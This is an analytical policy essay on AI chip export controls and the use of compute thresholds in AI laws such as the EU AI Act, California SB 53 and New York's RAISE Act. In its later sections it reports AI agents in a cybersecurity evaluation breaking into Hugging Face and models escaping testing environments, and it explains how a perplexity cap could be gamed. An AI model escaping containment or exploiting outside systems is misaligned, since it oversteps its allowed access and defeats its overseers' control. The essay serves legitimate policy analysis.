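The main evidence against the controls' effectiveness is the quality of Chinese models. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese, and they were only months behind the strongest American models. The usual example of success despite the controls is V3, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it in under two months on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took roughly 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used, and V3 did better on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

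DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until the 2023 rule, and its engineers worked hard to keep the processors busy despite the slow links between them. The model is therefore good evidence that the 2022 transfer test was a mistake, as BIS had already concluded. Little can be inferred from it about the 2023 rule, because chips bought before a ban keep working for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips rather than money.

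Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese developers toward more efficient methods. Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, the controls have hurt Z.AI less than the loss of chips would suggest. But American companies seek the same efficiency gains even though they face no embargo, and they can apply what Chinese developers publish to far larger clusters, so greater efficiency doesn't make up for China's shortage of chips.

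### Chinese chipmaking and lost sales

Critics warned from the start that Chinese suppliers would take over the market American companies had to leave. A constituent raised this objection to the 2022 rule through a member of Congress, and BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. Huawei has since built the Ascend 910C, which published estimates put at about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That gives it a score of roughly 12,500, well above the level at which an American exporter would need a license.

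China's difficulty is making enough chips, as Epoch AI's projection of Huawei's output shows. The 2022 rule's limits on chip sales give Huawei customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia, but its less famous limits on chipmaking equipment hold down how many chips Huawei can make for them. The Chinese government was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before 2022. The controls have probably sped that effort up, but it would have gone on without them, and there is no good estimate of how much difference they have made.

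Export controls have cost Nvidia money. After the US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use. Later losses are harder to attribute to the controls, because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the US government had agreed to allow it again. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can also sell an H200 that it is barred from shipping to China to another buyer. That scarcity is presumably why the January 2026 rule made exporters certify that American buyers had enough chips. Nvidia had fewer alternatives for the H20, because it had designed the chip for China and few buyers elsewhere wanted it.

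## What do the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds do, and do they catch the right models?

A compute threshold only determines which models are subject to a set of duties, so its value depends on what those duties are and whether the models above it are the ones that need watching. Five American and European measures have used compute thresholds for general-purpose models.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
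|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security for the weights and safety test results to the government | Ended January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report, report safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
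| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Enacted |

The American order also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% utilization. The order didn't directly require anyone to test a model or protect its weights. But Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that a company required to report on its tests and security would look irresponsible if it had none.

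Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of parameters and users.

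The three state laws are lighter. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) classes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the National Law Review, California's law gives every developer of a model above the threshold 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours in urgent cases. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the office regular risk assessments. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

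### Why these numbers?

Neither the order nor the Act explains how its drafters chose a number. The best clue is the models that existed at the time. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest models of 2023, took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train, so the EU threshold was just below these models and the American one just above them. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported as passing 10^26. The American government would have received reports on the next generation of models, while the EU also wanted to check the current one.

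The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced models" as a group that changes over time, which would mean that the Commission should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. The Commission has the power to do so, but the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and training xAI's Grok 4 took about 50 times that much compute.

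The order's threshold for biological models is harder to defend. The drafters may have set it lower because biological tools such as AlphaFold 2 need little compute. But Heim and Koessler are unsure that a compute threshold makes sense in biology at all, because researchers know less about scaling laws there and data quality matters more.

The states kept the order's 10^26 threshold after the order was revoked. In California the number is also hard to change. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the law's definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly. Instead, starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the thresholds need updating, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. The legislature would then have to make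 any change itself.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the most careful case for compute thresholds, and they support using them only as an initial filter. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk." They argue that a threshold should pick out models for notification and testing, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards a developer needs.

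Compute works well as a filter, which has to be quick and inexpensive to apply. Because large runs are expensive, companies estimate their compute before they start, so a rule can require strong security while training is still under way. A capability test can't trigger that requirement in time because there is no model to test before training starts. Compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer can often tune a model to score lower on a particular benchmark without making it less useful, but cutting compute without improving the algorithm makes the model worse.

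Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run costs roughly $70 million at 10^26 operations and $7 million at 10^25, on what they call rather optimistic assumptions. Even the lower threshold exempts nearly all university laboratories and small companies. Regulators use similar shortcuts elsewhere, such as in the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although the number of users is a weak indicator of how harmful a platform is.

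*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that how much a mistake matters depends on what the threshold triggers. If it only triggers registration, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork. If it triggers limits on deployment, the government needs a careful cost-benefit analysis. The paper argues that cost and compute may be the only workable measures until agencies can evaluate AI systems well themselves.

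This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but a much weaker answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones. A dangerous model that the filter misses never undergoes the later, more precise tests.

### Better algorithms, distillation and inference

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed a year later. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

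Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for, since neither the order nor the Act used compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. They accept that algorithms improve but expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

Distillation and fine-tuning make the problem worse. Ansari points out that distillation saves compute, which can keep a capable model below a threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A developer can therefore change what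 a model does while adding little to its total compute.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one pretrained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. They still recommend counting only pretraining compute, partly because later stages used so little, and setting the threshold lower to allow for the improvements. The EU chose to count later stages as well, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

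Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces its successful attempts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler had thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip generations. The comparison weakens their case for leaving later training stages out of the compute count, though it doesn't refute their expectation.

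Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a model below a threshold could also become as powerful as one above it if its user gave it more inference compute, letting it work longer on each problem. A model at GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase, though. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not work well, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which its developer can't know in advance.

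### Too many models above the line

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. To forecast later numbers, they projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Epoch AI's projections are higher, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

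A fixed threshold captures more models each year because training runs keep growing. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measures, the largest runs become ten times larger about every 17 months. Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, which would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. However, a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 doesn't become harmless because a larger one appears in 2028. A relative threshold suits a regulator that has limited staff or mainly wants to learn about new capabilities, while a fixed one suits a regulator worried about a particular level of capability. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a fixed threshold over time, since they allow models to reach the same capability with less compute.

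### Too few Claude models above it

The opposite error drew less attention until December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities," had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. AI companies usually keep such figures secret. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figures cover reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining.

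In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a correction by Mollick quoted on Simon Willison's blog. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded California's 10^26 FLOP threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably cross it soon.

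The disclosure also casts doubt on the forecasts that too many models will cross the threshold, because those forecasts rely partly on outside estimates for developers that don't publish their training compute. Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov concluded that several of them had probably used less than 10^26. If estimates for other companies are also too high, fewer models will cross the threshold than Kumar and Manning or Epoch AI expect.

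Even if the 10^26 threshold misses most Claude models, it may still cover Anthropic. McCandlish said "most," not all, and Nesov thinks the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, so Anthropic would still have to publish its safety framework. But the law's transparency reports and incident rules apply to particular models, and would not cover those below the threshold.

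In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said the rules did not cover this incident because they relied on the 10^26 line alone. That would be a serious failure, but the claim depends on how much compute OpenAI used to train the models involved, and the compute threshold may not be the only reason the incident wasn't covered. As enacted, SB 53 mostly defines a reportable incident by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify, however large the model was.

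On November 18, California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the governor had commissioned on updating the state's AI safety laws. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature applied standards to every company, the 10^26 line would matter less, though the state would probably still need a way to decide where to test first.

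### Anthropic's proposal to lower the line

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish argued that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Companies seldom ask for rules that would cover more of their own products, but Anthropic's belief is partly a guess, because it can't see other companies' figures.

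David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom President Trump appointed to advise on AI, objected that the lower threshold would burden startups. The objection has some merit. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $7 million. At the rate of chip improvement they cite, the same run would now cost about $3 million. That figure is optimistic, but a well-funded startup could afford even several times as much. Large companies can also afford lawyers and safety reports more easily, so a rule that Anthropic finds tolerable could still hurt a smaller rival.

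The objection is much weaker if the lower line applies only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes. California's $500 million revenue test would exempt almost any startup. But SB 53 uses that test only for its heavier duties, so if legislators simply replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in the existing law, startups above the new line would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that the lower line would cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028.

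### Revenue, capability tests and loss

A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects startups better than a compute threshold does. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to win over opponents, according to the California Assembly analysis. But revenue describes the company, not the model. A new company with rich investors and no customers could train a very dangerous system and stay under any revenue threshold, so a revenue test works better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

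Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does. They could catch a model such as DeepSeek's, which fell below California's threshold in 2025, although government tests cited by the Carnegie Endowment found it far easier to hijack than comparable American models. But without a first filter, a regulator would have to test every model. Heim and Koessler therefore prefer to use compute first and capability tests afterward. They also discuss effective compute, which adjusts the count of operations for better algorithms but is much harder to measure.

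In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that models also be measured by the loss they reach in pretraining, which is often expressed as perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his case for using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A commenter from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, thought this much better than compute alone because loss reflects gains in efficiency. Two companies that reach the same loss with very different amounts of compute would face the same limit.

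Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning, so a cap on it would encourage companies to do more of that kind of training, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the cap rose.

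Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but show how a company could cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, the worst possible score, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but detecting subtler versions might require access to the company's training data and code. They think a third party could compare companies by testing every model on the same text. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems without crossing a limit on loss.
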